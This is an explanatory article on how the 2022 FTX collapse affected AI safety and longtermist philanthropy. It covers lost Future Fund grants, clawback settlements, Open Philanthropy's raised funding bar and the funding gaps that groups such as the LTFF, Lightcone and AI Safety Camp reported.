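# How the FTX collapse reshaped AI safety and longtermist funding

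## What FTX's philanthropy had promised, and what was lost

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw deposits that the company had largely spent, invested or given away. The failure also ended a new philanthropy that had been expected to give a great deal of money to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI.

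That philanthropy leaned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermist grants mostly fund work on AI risk and pandemics, and the community of people who worry about them. That community grew largely out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or hour. Bankman-Fried was one of its most visible donors. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that he often told journalists his only reason for going into finance was "earning to give", the EA advice to take a well-paid job in order to give more away. The movement already had one very large funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

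The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as the longtermist arm of the FTX Foundation. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, advised it. It lasted less than nine months before its team resigned in an open letter. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report, dates the resignation to 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates it to the Thursday, which was still 10 November in the United States. In the letter, quoted at length in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* (Cheney, 2022), the team warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

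### Four kinds of money

Within days of the collapse, Kahn wrote of billions of dollars in lost charity, while Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* put the grants that would never arrive at about $90 million. Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. Expected money is giving that grantees and other funders planned around before anyone had promised or paid it. A committed grant is one the funder has promised to a named recipient, and the part that matters in a collapse is the amount not yet paid. Paid money has reached the recipient's account, though some of it may still be open to clawback, a bankrupt company's legal demand that recipients return money it paid out before it failed.

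The largest figures for expected money come from Bankman-Fried's fortune, nearly all of which was supposedly destined for charity. Kahn puts it at more than $22 billion at one point in its rise, and Bloomberg at $26 billion at its peak, but nobody could budget on that. The Future Fund had a more usable target of at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. At the launch, CryptoGlobe's *Billion Dollar Philanthropy* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried hoped to donate over a billion dollars "over the next few years" and more after that. If "a few" means three to five, that is $200 million to $330 million a year, or somewhat more. Several hundred million dollars a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the expected funding that was lost, though it covered every cause the foundation cared about, from pandemics to economic growth, and none of it was backed by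 a signed agreement.

The fund committed much less. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by 1 September the total was $160 million. Reuters described the June sum as money "spent", and later accounts often treat the September sum as money given, but both figures count awards, whether or not the money had been paid out. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) added another $50 million for regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on its behalf. Some of that money may be counted twice, since the June total already included regrants.

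The only public figure for unpaid promises is $90 million, which Bloomberg attributed to a single unnamed person familiar with the matter. Subtracting it from $160 million leaves $70 million paid, and subtracting it from $210 million leaves $120 million. Any award the fund made after 1 September would raise the amount paid. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, puts FTX's giving from 2021 on at $190 million to explicitly philanthropic causes and $93 million to political ones. Its philanthropic total covers more than the Future Fund, so it cannot show how much the fund itself paid.

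The published lists of awards also included some grants that would never have been paid even if FTX had stayed solvent, because the intended recipients declined them. Our World in Data, a group that publishes statistics on global problems, turned down an offer of $7.5 million after due diligence. MITRE, a research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapon security and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website.

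Korbinian Kettnaker, whom Howcroft interviewed for Reuters, left a doctorate at Cambridge after a promised Future Fund grant went unpaid. The fund had awarded Kettnaker $158,000 to study the philosophy of computer science. Kettnaker began in October 2022, before any of the money had come, expecting it in time for the first end-of-term bill. Tuition was about £27,000 a year, and living costs were another £18,000. After the collapse, Kettnaker's college set a deadline of 31 January 2023 for finding other funds. Kettnaker found none, asked the university to hold the place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. A list of awards would count the grant as $158,000 of giving, although it was only committed and never paid. Kettnaker had relied on the commitment as though it were a payment, as most people with an award letter from a billionaire's foundation probably would have.

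### How much of it was for AI safety

The best public estimate of the Future Fund's AI safety funding comes from Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025. It gives about $20 million for February to June 2022 and about $32 million for February to August, a total that includes the first figure. McAleese used the fund's grants database, which survives in archived form, and counted only work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The figures exclude work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs. The largest example in the overview is $5 million to Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant called Elicit. Another $1.5 million went to Lionel Levine at Cornell for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend.

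McAleese left out grants made after 1 August, reasoning that recipients had to return many of them. Payments that FTX made in the three months before its bankruptcy were the most exposed to clawback.

Even so, McAleese acknowledges that the $32 million may be too high, because the database recorded awards, some of which may never have been paid. If the unpaid $90 million had been spread evenly across the fund's causes, roughly half of the AI safety money would never have been paid. The true share is presumably smaller, since the earlier grants had had more time to clear. Money received before the August cut-off was also less secure than it seemed, because some organisations later repaid grants they had received well before then. However, the $32 million could also be too low, because the fund updated its public list only quarterly and the list was incomplete when grantmaking stopped.

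This was still a lot for a young field. The fund committed $32 million to AI safety in about five months, a rate of some $75 million a year. Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on it in all of 2023, by McAleese's count. The comparison slightly overstates FTX's likely long-term giving, because a new fund with a backlog of good applicants will spend quickly at first. But people in the field could reasonably have concluded in the summer of 2022 that the field's budget was about to double. AI safety was not the fund's main beneficiary. Kahn lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million for Longview, a grantmaker that had MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Together, these two awards nearly equal all the AI safety grants McAleese finds from the fund.

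### The Anthropic stake

Some published totals are much larger. *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, repeated that figure in describing the threat to safety funding. But $500 million of it was a single purchase of shares in Anthropic, an AI company that presented itself as safety-minded. Without the shares, about $30 million remains, very close to McAleese's estimate.

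The $500 million purchase fits none of the four categories. Anthropic got the cash and FTX got part of the company, at a valuation of $3.4 billion according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). Investors buy shares to own something of value, and FTX still owned these after the bankruptcy, so the purchase price was not money that grantees lost in November 2022. Anthropic arguably spent some of it on safety research, and people who think the company's existence makes AI safer will want to count more of it as safety funding.

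In February 2024 a judge approved the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares to repay its creditors, Unchained reported. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake that March for $884 million, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) quotes from the *Times*. The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, funds that Fidelity manages and the Ford Foundation. About two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares in $450 Million Sale*. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, more than eight times everything the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. Had FTX been honest and solvent, and had Bankman-Fried sold at the same price and kept his promise to give the money away, this one investment would have covered the hoped-for billion dollars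 of giving.

### Clawbacks and settlements

Recipients who had already been paid could not be sure they would keep the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate seek the return of payments the company made in the 90 days before filing, which for FTX meant back to 13 August 2022. The estate can also sue over older transfers, generally up to two years back, if the company was insolvent at the time and did not get fair value in exchange. Grants are exposed to this second kind of claim almost by definition, because a donor gets no such value in return. FTX had two years from the filing to bring these cases. On 5 February 2023 it asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt entities to return it by the end of the month, and warned of legal action against those who did not.

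At first, the collapse mainly froze money. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness group, told Bloomberg that it had received $350,000 in August 2022 and was leaving it unspent. It had already used an earlier $25,000, wired from North Dimension, one of the companies in the bankruptcy. About a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer. He told Reuters in April 2023 that none of the recipients he had spoken to had yet received a formal demand letter, and that many would wait.

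The largest settlement on the EA side came from Effective Ventures, two linked charities in Britain and the United States that were then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and others. The charities announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The repayment therefore included grants made before the 90-day line. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of it, according to a Charity Commission text quoted in *habryka's quick takes*, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. The money came from what FTX had given or from donors who knew they were paying for a settlement, so other supporters' gifts did not go to FTX's creditors.

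Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, had a harder time. Its head reports in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that it returned around half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major longtermist donor, gave $1.7 million towards the settlement. Part of this was an advance on any future donations, which would thus help pay for work Lightcone had already done. Tallinn would withhold half of each donation until the total withheld reached $1.29 million.

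BERI, a non-profit that supports research on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. In October 2023 the estate sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In total, the estate recovered or investigated more than $33 million in grants paid to the Center for AI Safety and Effective Ventures.

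The FTX estate ended up with more than enough to repay what it owed. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reports recoveries of as much as $16.3 billion against about $11 billion owed, though customers missed most of bitcoin's rise in price after the collapse. The Effective Ventures settlement was about a sixth of one percent of those recoveries.

### Plans that rested on the money

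The Future Fund probably paid out about $100 million. It had hoped to give more than a billion over a few years, backed by a fortune of over $20 billion. AI safety received at most a few tens of millions, and recipients had to return some of that. Judged by the money FTX had actually paid out, the field lost fairly little, and it had relied on FTX money for less than a year.

Some people, however, had already acted on the expectation of money they had not yet received. Kettnaker had enrolled. The Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian group that supports gifted children's online education, had been expecting several years of support and, Cheney reported, was scrambling for other donors a week after the collapse. Open Philanthropy had by then said that it might help some of those affected. The expectation of FTX funding had also begun to displace other people's giving before the collapse.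 In October 2022, at least one small donor was leaning away from longtermist charities because they thought FTX and others already had them covered.

FTX influenced Lightcone's largest project, a Berkeley campus for conferences and visiting researchers, although it never gave money directly for the campus. Lightcone bought a hotel property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Because FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, Lightcone's head never meant the campus to break even and originally projected a shortfall of $1 million a year for donors to cover.

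## How Open Philanthropy paused its grants and raised its bar

For most of those who lost FTX money, Open Philanthropy was the only other funder large enough to replace it. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced the pause in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022). The pause covered new commitments in three programmes: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky expected it to last about a month.

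The pause had broad exemptions. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to be good enough, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and pay to prevent serious disruption at its core grantees. It kept applications open but would not evaluate most of them until the pause ended. Karnofsky also said that none of the money Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX, and that the organization still expected to spend billions on longtermist work over the coming decades.

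Open Philanthropy wanted the time to rethink its funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. If a funder ranks possible grants from best to worst and funds them in order until the budget runs out, the bar is the value per dollar of the last grant it makes. Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy had no precise bar. Its grantmakers worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject.

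Karnofsky gave three reasons why the bar had to rise. FTX's grantees would now be turning to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's shares had dropped. And the longtermist community was growing, along with Open Philanthropy's rate of spending.

Only the first of these had anything to do with FTX. Alexander Berger, the other co-chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had lost almost half of its available assets over 2022. The fall in the stock market had already led it to change the bar for global health midway through the year, and to give $350 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. The longtermist bar would probably have gone up in 2023 even if FTX had not collapsed. Open Philanthropy never published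 an estimate of how much each cause contributed to the rise.

### The argument over a funder of last resort

More projects now needed Open Philanthropy's money, and it had a good deal less than before. A funder that wants to do the most good per dollar pays for the best projects first. Open Philanthropy would therefore have to raise its bar, funding a smaller share of the projects it considered and rejecting some it would once have funded.

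The second premise is the weak point. Open Philanthropy's capital was limited, but it chose its budget for each year and could have spent more in 2023 and less later. A commenter named Jakob urged this under Karnofsky's announcement. Jakob recalled that Open Philanthropy had for years blamed the slow growth of its longtermist giving on a shortage of good, ready projects. Jakob argued that there were now plenty, already running and vetted by people it trusted. Sudden cuts would hurt the founders and might drive some of them out of the community, and future founders would notice. Jakob concluded that Open Philanthropy should act for a while as an "insurer of last resort".

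James Ozden replied that FTX's vetting was weaker evidence of a project's quality than Jakob thought. The Future Fund had presumably applied a lower bar because so much more money was available, so its approval did not show that a project would clear a higher one. Ozden also doubted that bridge funding would help, since the projects might find no new funder for years. To him, three months of funding to help people move on seemed a better use of money than another year of support for work below the bar.

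Jakob conceded that the bar should rise somewhat, but suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. This seems right, because a funder can learn little about FTX's best grants from the fact that FTX had a lower bar. Open Philanthropy later took a similar view when it ranked some of FTX's grants alongside its own. Jakob also argued that a funder that can predict its bar will fall should lower it now, because otherwise it will turn down grants that are better than some it makes later.

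That made the outlook for new donors important. Another commenter, Denkenberger, argued that if the movement kept producing billionaires, it could justify spending at the 2022 rate or faster despite the collapse. Large new funding did eventually appear. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders compiled in 2026, forecasts $250 million that year from the OpenAI Foundation, which had given the field nothing in 2025. But bridge funding from late 2022 would have had to last more than three years to reach that money, and nobody could have known in advance how long the gap would be.

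### What FTX's grantees got

Six days after announcing the pause, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people working in its longtermist areas who had been hurt by the Future Fund's failure. They could apply if promised money had never arrived, if they had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, or if they had been counting on a regrant from one of FTX's recipients. Open Philanthropy would judge them by the same standard as everyone else, and it warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. However, it would give some weight to stability and continuity, which met a small part of Jakob's request.

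Open Philanthropy did not offer to cover clawbacks. One commenter had suggested that it do so, thinking this might cost little and would spare grantees a lot of worry. Another pointed out that insurance attracts lawsuits, since an injured person has much more reason to sue a penniless student if the student is insured. Likewise, the FTX estate would have had more reason to pursue small grantees if it had known that a rich foundation would cover their clawbacks.

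Donors able to give six figures or more could contribute to the effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them suitable applications. Contributing would mostly have saved Open Philanthropy money, since it would have funded many of the same grants anyway.

Open Philanthropy eventually reported $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. It listed its grants to organisations separately, without a total, so the full amount of its support for Future Fund grantees is unknown.

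Two grants to AI safety organisations from November 2022 appear to have replaced FTX funding. One went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align AI systems with human interests and had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return the money, which it said morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called this an easy decision because it had not spent most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records a grant of exactly $1.25 million over two years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The page does not mention FTX, but the matching amount and the timing make it almost certain that the grant was a replacement.

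The evidence on the Center for AI Safety is weaker. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.16 million grant that November, while FTX had given the centre at least $6.5 million. The timing fits, but the amounts differ and no public evidence connects the two. Open Philanthropy might have made the grant anyway, since it gave the centre another $4.03 million the following April, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. Open Philanthropy then ended its support with a $1.87 million exit grant, enough for about a year of operations, according to its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*.

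### Ranking eighteen months of grants

The pause ended around the turn of the year, after about seven weeks. Karnofsky explained the new bar and the three-step method behind it on 30 January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

Open Philanthropy first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. A grant was supposed to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Open Philanthropy split some grants because the first million dollars to a project may do much more good than the second.

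Karnofsky next worked out a yearly budget by estimating how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if the capital available for longtermist work would last 20 to 50 years. Open Philanthropy had not settled how to divide its money between causes, so he assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of the total. Its share up to then had been about 30%.

Finally, Karnofsky divided the ranked list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each cut-off. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would also fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate.

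About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months, by dollar value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable point estimate of the share that would still qualify. He stressed that the other 45% would no longer qualify because the alternatives had improved, not because the grants had been bad.

An applicant could easily misread the 55%, which is a share of money, as a chance of success. Haydn Belfield, a commenter who tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database, found 142 grants worth about $235 million. The smallest was $2,400, while the ten largest made up more than half of the money. Moving one grant across the cut-off, the $38.9 million awarded to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, would change the share by about 17 percentage points.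 The higher bar could therefore have excluded far more or far less than 45% of small grants. Another commenter asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, which would have been more useful to most applicants.

### The arithmetic of the budget

The budget calculation resembles that of a pension. If a fund starts with capital C, earns a real return r each year and must be empty after n years, it can spend the same amount every year:

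annual spending = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With $1 billion and a real return of 5%, a funder could spend about $80 million a year for 20 years or $55 million a year for 50. It could spend $50 million a year indefinitely without reducing the capital. The first two figures match the percentages in Karnofsky's notes, roughly 8% and 5.5% of the initial capital.

Karnofsky called the difference between the two horizons, nearly a third, "not huge". Other uncertainties affected the budget more. Raising the longtermist share from 30% to 50% would increase the budget by two thirds, and losing half the capital would halve it at any horizon.

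Open Philanthropy started below the 20-year rate. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before reaching it, which implies a starting rate of about $40 million a year for every billion dollars of capital. At a 5% return, the capital would still have grown. He wanted room to increase spending because good opportunities seemed likely to multiply faster than the money over the next few years.

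Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter, thought this far too slow. Many forecasters expected transformative AI well within 20 years, and if they were right, money saved for the 2040s might come too late to matter. Cirstea suggested spending at least the AI portion in five to ten years, which on the same assumptions would allow $130 million to $230 million a year for each billion dollars. Karnofsky answered in March 2023 that money might be most useful in the last years before such AI, because it would be clearer what to do. Even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait, Karnofsky added, was some reason to hold money back. Karnofsky had also looked over the ranked list and did not think the grants just below the bar were good enough to justify faster spending.

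The answer depends on whether money can buy good work quickly when it is needed. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explained the funder's rapid expansion by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". This was also true in 2023, which favours Cirstea's position. But Open Philanthropy had much less money in 2023 than in 2026 and, by its own account, fewer projects that could use it well.

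In principle, Karnofsky would have preferred to set the bar by estimating how much good each grant does per dollar, including grants not yet thought of. Open Philanthropy would then fund anything better than the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never trusted the results enough to overrule less formal judgement. Doing it properly would also have taken time that staff could use to find and investigate grants.

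Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked how much the bar had risen in expected value, perhaps twofold or threefold. Karnofsky had no good answer, because the budget method ranked grants without measuring how much better one was than another. Open Philanthropy could say what share of its old grants now fell short, but not how much good it would forgo by turning such grants down.

### Should the tiers have been public?

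A commenter using the name weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. People starting new projects could then see what it valued, other funders could support work they thought it had underrated, and outsiders could challenge its judgement, as GiveWell already invited them to do in global health.

Several others saw problems with publishing the tiers. One was that readers would take a tier as a verdict on an organisation, when it applied to one grant and rested partly on private information. Jason, a commenter, noted that Open Philanthropy had drawn up the list quickly to find a cut-off, so it had little reason to rank grants accurately if they were far from that cut-off. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to consult 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to dispute their tier. The heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone volunteered to have their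 tiers published, however low. Jonas Vollmer of the Atlas Fellowship volunteered too, then withdrew the offer after concluding that people would misread the numbers.

These are good reasons not to publish a ranking of grantees. Others in the discussion proposed telling each grantee its own tier privately, and the reasons are much weaker against that. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing this either. A group with a tier 5 grant therefore had no direct way of knowing that its renewal was in doubt, although Karnofsky promised to end funding in a way that left grantees time to plan.

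### More money, and perhaps the same bar

Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years despite the higher bar. A funder can raise its bar and still spend more if good proposals grow faster than its budget. Suppose a funder with $100 million receives good proposals worth $150 million and pays for two thirds of them. If it later has $120 million and receives good proposals worth $300 million, it can pay for only 40% of them, but it spends a fifth more.

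The forecast took a while to come true for AI safety. Three of the large AI grants from 2022 on Belfield's list total $38 million, and the November awards to ARC and the Center for AI Safety bring the sum to $45 million. These grants alone nearly match McAleese's $46 million for all of 2023, so spending on AI probably fell that year, though the two counts may not include exactly the same kinds of work.

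The steep rise came in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the 2023 figure only by coincidence, because it leaves out policy and other work. A broader count that adds security and field-building (recruiting and training new people) is several times larger.

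| What the figure counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | $46m | | | |
| Technical AI safety only, from Coefficient Giving | | $46m | $157m | |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building, from Coefficient Giving | | $168m | $351m | over $1bn |
| AI safety, in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | | | $400m | $1bn |

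In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, made in July 2026, is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That equals everything the FTX Future Fund had awarded, across all its causes, by September 2022. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Redwood Research, which had received two grants of about $10 million each, according to Belfield's list, will now get more than $70 million over two years.

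None of these sources shows that Coefficient Giving lowered its bar. Such a large increase in spending could mean that it now accepts weaker proposals, or equally that there are more strong ones. Coefficient Giving's own account favours the second explanation. In its 2025 letter, it said that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas. In September 2026, it still expected to say no "to many proposals, even good ones".

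Its budget has clearly grown, however. In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described Good Ventures as already approaching the rate of spending needed for its founders' plan to give away their fortune. Giving has risen steeply since, so either the expected money has grown or the founders plan to give it away faster. Coefficient Giving suggested that the expected money had grown when it raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, citing "growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures" and others. By Karnofsky's method, a bigger budget would lower the cut-off if the list of grants stayed the same. But the list has changed a great deal since 2023, and Coefficient Giving has not published new figures like the 40% and 70% that would show where the cut-off now falls.

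## The funding gaps that AI safety organisations reported

After FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants, many AI safety organisations asked the public for money in 2023. Most of them reported a funding gap, which is the cost of the grants or activities judged worth funding minus the money available for them over the same period. For a grantmaker, the gap is the cost of all the grants above its bar that it cannot afford. For an ordinary charity, it is more often the amount needed to keep operating. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) calls the term nebulous and uses it loosely to mean good opportunities going unfunded.

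A fund can receive many applications without having a funding gap, since most of them may be weak. A funder with plenty of money may also reject good projects because it has too few staff to assess them, and more donations would not solve that problem. A fund whose donors give mainly in December can run out of cash in September even if it raises enough over the year, in which case it needs only to borrow or wait.

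Lightcone launched Lightspeed Grants on 7 June 2023 with $5 million for the first round (Habryka, 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*). About 600 applicants asked for roughly $150 million, or $350 million if every project got the most it could use. The budget covered about 3% of the lower figure. Skoglund and Jona pointed out that this did not establish a funding gap, because nobody outside the scheme knew how many of the unfunded projects had met the standard for funding.

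One of the round's evaluators estimated that about $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard they had used in earlier grant rounds elsewhere, and that more time might have turned up another $5 million to $10 million. The evaluator expected Lightspeed to give away $5 million to $10 million, which leaves a gap of at least $5 million. But a commenter who modelled the round put the high-quality requests at $2 million to $3 million, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. On that central estimate, Lightspeed had more than enough money. The gap was probably real, because the evaluator had read applications and the commenter was guessing. But it was about a tenth of the gap implied by the raw requests, and it depended on one person's standard, formed partly in years when money was easier to get.

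### The Long-Term Future Fund and its sister

The most detailed figures come from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It uses donations to make mostly small grants, many of them for AI safety. The LTFF is part of EA Funds, as is the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that build the effective altruism community.

The LTFF raised its bar twice after November 2022, first because longtermist money had become scarcer and then because it was worried about its own cash. Linch, one of its managers, explained that it held on to some grants that fell between the old bar and the new one while it waited for donations or tried to interest other funders. Funding gaps are hard to measure because a funder can always eliminate its own by raising its bar until the remaining grants fit the budget. The LTFF measured its gap against the lower of the two new bars. Its chair, Asya Bergal, estimated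 that it could usefully give away $1 million a month at that level.

In the summer of 2023 EA Funds announced that it was separating from Open Philanthropy. The two had shared staff as well as money. Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, both worked at Open Philanthropy and would step down as fund chairs. EA Funds wanted small projects to depend less on one funder, and people to feel freer to disagree with that funder. Some of its managers had given Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary. Each organisation also wanted protection from the other's mistakes.

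Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It did not match donations from very large funders, because relying on them would defeat the purpose.

The appeal for donations followed on 29 August, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. The LTFF wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, with $1 million a month for grants and $200,000 for running costs. It expected $700,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short. Another $2 million from donors would close the gap, since Open Philanthropy would add a further $2.1 million before reaching its limit. The fund therefore asked donors for $2.7 million in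 all.

Linch (2023) reported that by 13 September the LTFF had $1.1 million in the bank or firmly promised, worth $3.3 million with the match. Spread over six months, that was $550,000 a month against a target of $1 million. The EAIF had $500,000, worth $1.5 million with the match, or $250,000 a month against a target of $800,000. After subtracting these matched funds, the six-month gaps were $2.7 million for the LTFF and $3.3 million for the EAIF.

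Even so, Linch thought neither fund was "very funding constrained" any longer. The count excluded any uncertain funding, several large donors were considering gifts, and regular donations would keep arriving. This view was reasonable for the LTFF, which could now make all the grants it would choose with $1 million to spend, and about half of the additional grants it would make with $5 million. It is less convincing for the EAIF, which had less than a third of the money it wanted and for which Linch gave no separate reason.

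Some of the trouble was timing. Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Most of the $350 reflects the match, which turned $100 into $300. The $140 figure implies an interest rate of about 160% a year, which a commenter, TylerMaule, found implausible because the fund could surely borrow against its December donations. Linch replied that the fund could borrow against firm promises, but had to plan as though hoped-for gifts would not come.

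The shortage lasted too long to be only a cash-flow problem. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the Long-Term Future Fund's grants at $6.67 million for 2023 and its plans for 2024 at $8.4 million. Both figures are well under the $12 million a year that the fund had thought worth spending.

In April 2025, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds would join the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run it until 2020, with a target date of 1 July. By then Open Philanthropy paid for EA Funds' operations but none of its grants, so their grant funding was still separate. calebp, Robinson and Howie acknowledged that projects competing with the centre might find it harder to get money.

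### What other organisations asked for

Lightcone appealed for $3 million to $6 million in June 2023. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, its head, Habryka (2023), blamed the shortfall on the collapse of FTX. About $1.7 million would go on loan interest and the upkeep of its Berkeley campus, $1.5 million on salaries and $500,000 on other projects. Lightcone might also owe the FTX estate up to $4 million.

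When asked what the money would achieve, Habryka said it would mostly pay debts and keep Lightcone from going bankrupt. In the worst case, Lightcone would default on its loan and have to sell the campus. Renovating the property had also used up money that Lightcone would otherwise have had in the bank. For the charity this was a serious funding gap, but donations to fill it would have directly funded little additional AI safety research.

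In October, Open Philanthropy awarded Lightcone $2.96 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes $370,000 of this as an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects. The remaining $2.59 million was about $1.3 million a year, less than half of the lower target.

AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers try out research in teams, asked for far less. It could run its tenth edition for $58,000 with two organisers and no stipends, or for $313,000 with three organisers and stipends for about 165 people. It had frozen $255,000 in case the FTX estate claimed it, and in June 2023 it had stopped paying its three staff. The organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

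Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) reported in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that five donors had offered $7,000, which would lapse unless another $21,000 came in. A commenter on AI Safety Camp's next appeal estimated that the fundraiser eventually brought in about $60,000. The organisers found more money elsewhere, and the edition cost $189,000. A year later they were appealing again, with $6,000 raised towards a minimum of $15,000.

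| Appeal | Budget | Sum sought | Sum raised | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, August 2023 | $6.2m for six months | $2.7m in donations | $1.1m by mid-September, or $3.3m with the match | FTX, falling markets, a new relationship with Open Philanthropy |
| EAIF, August 2023 | $5m for six months | $1.7m in donations | $0.5m by mid-September, or $1.5m with the match | The same |
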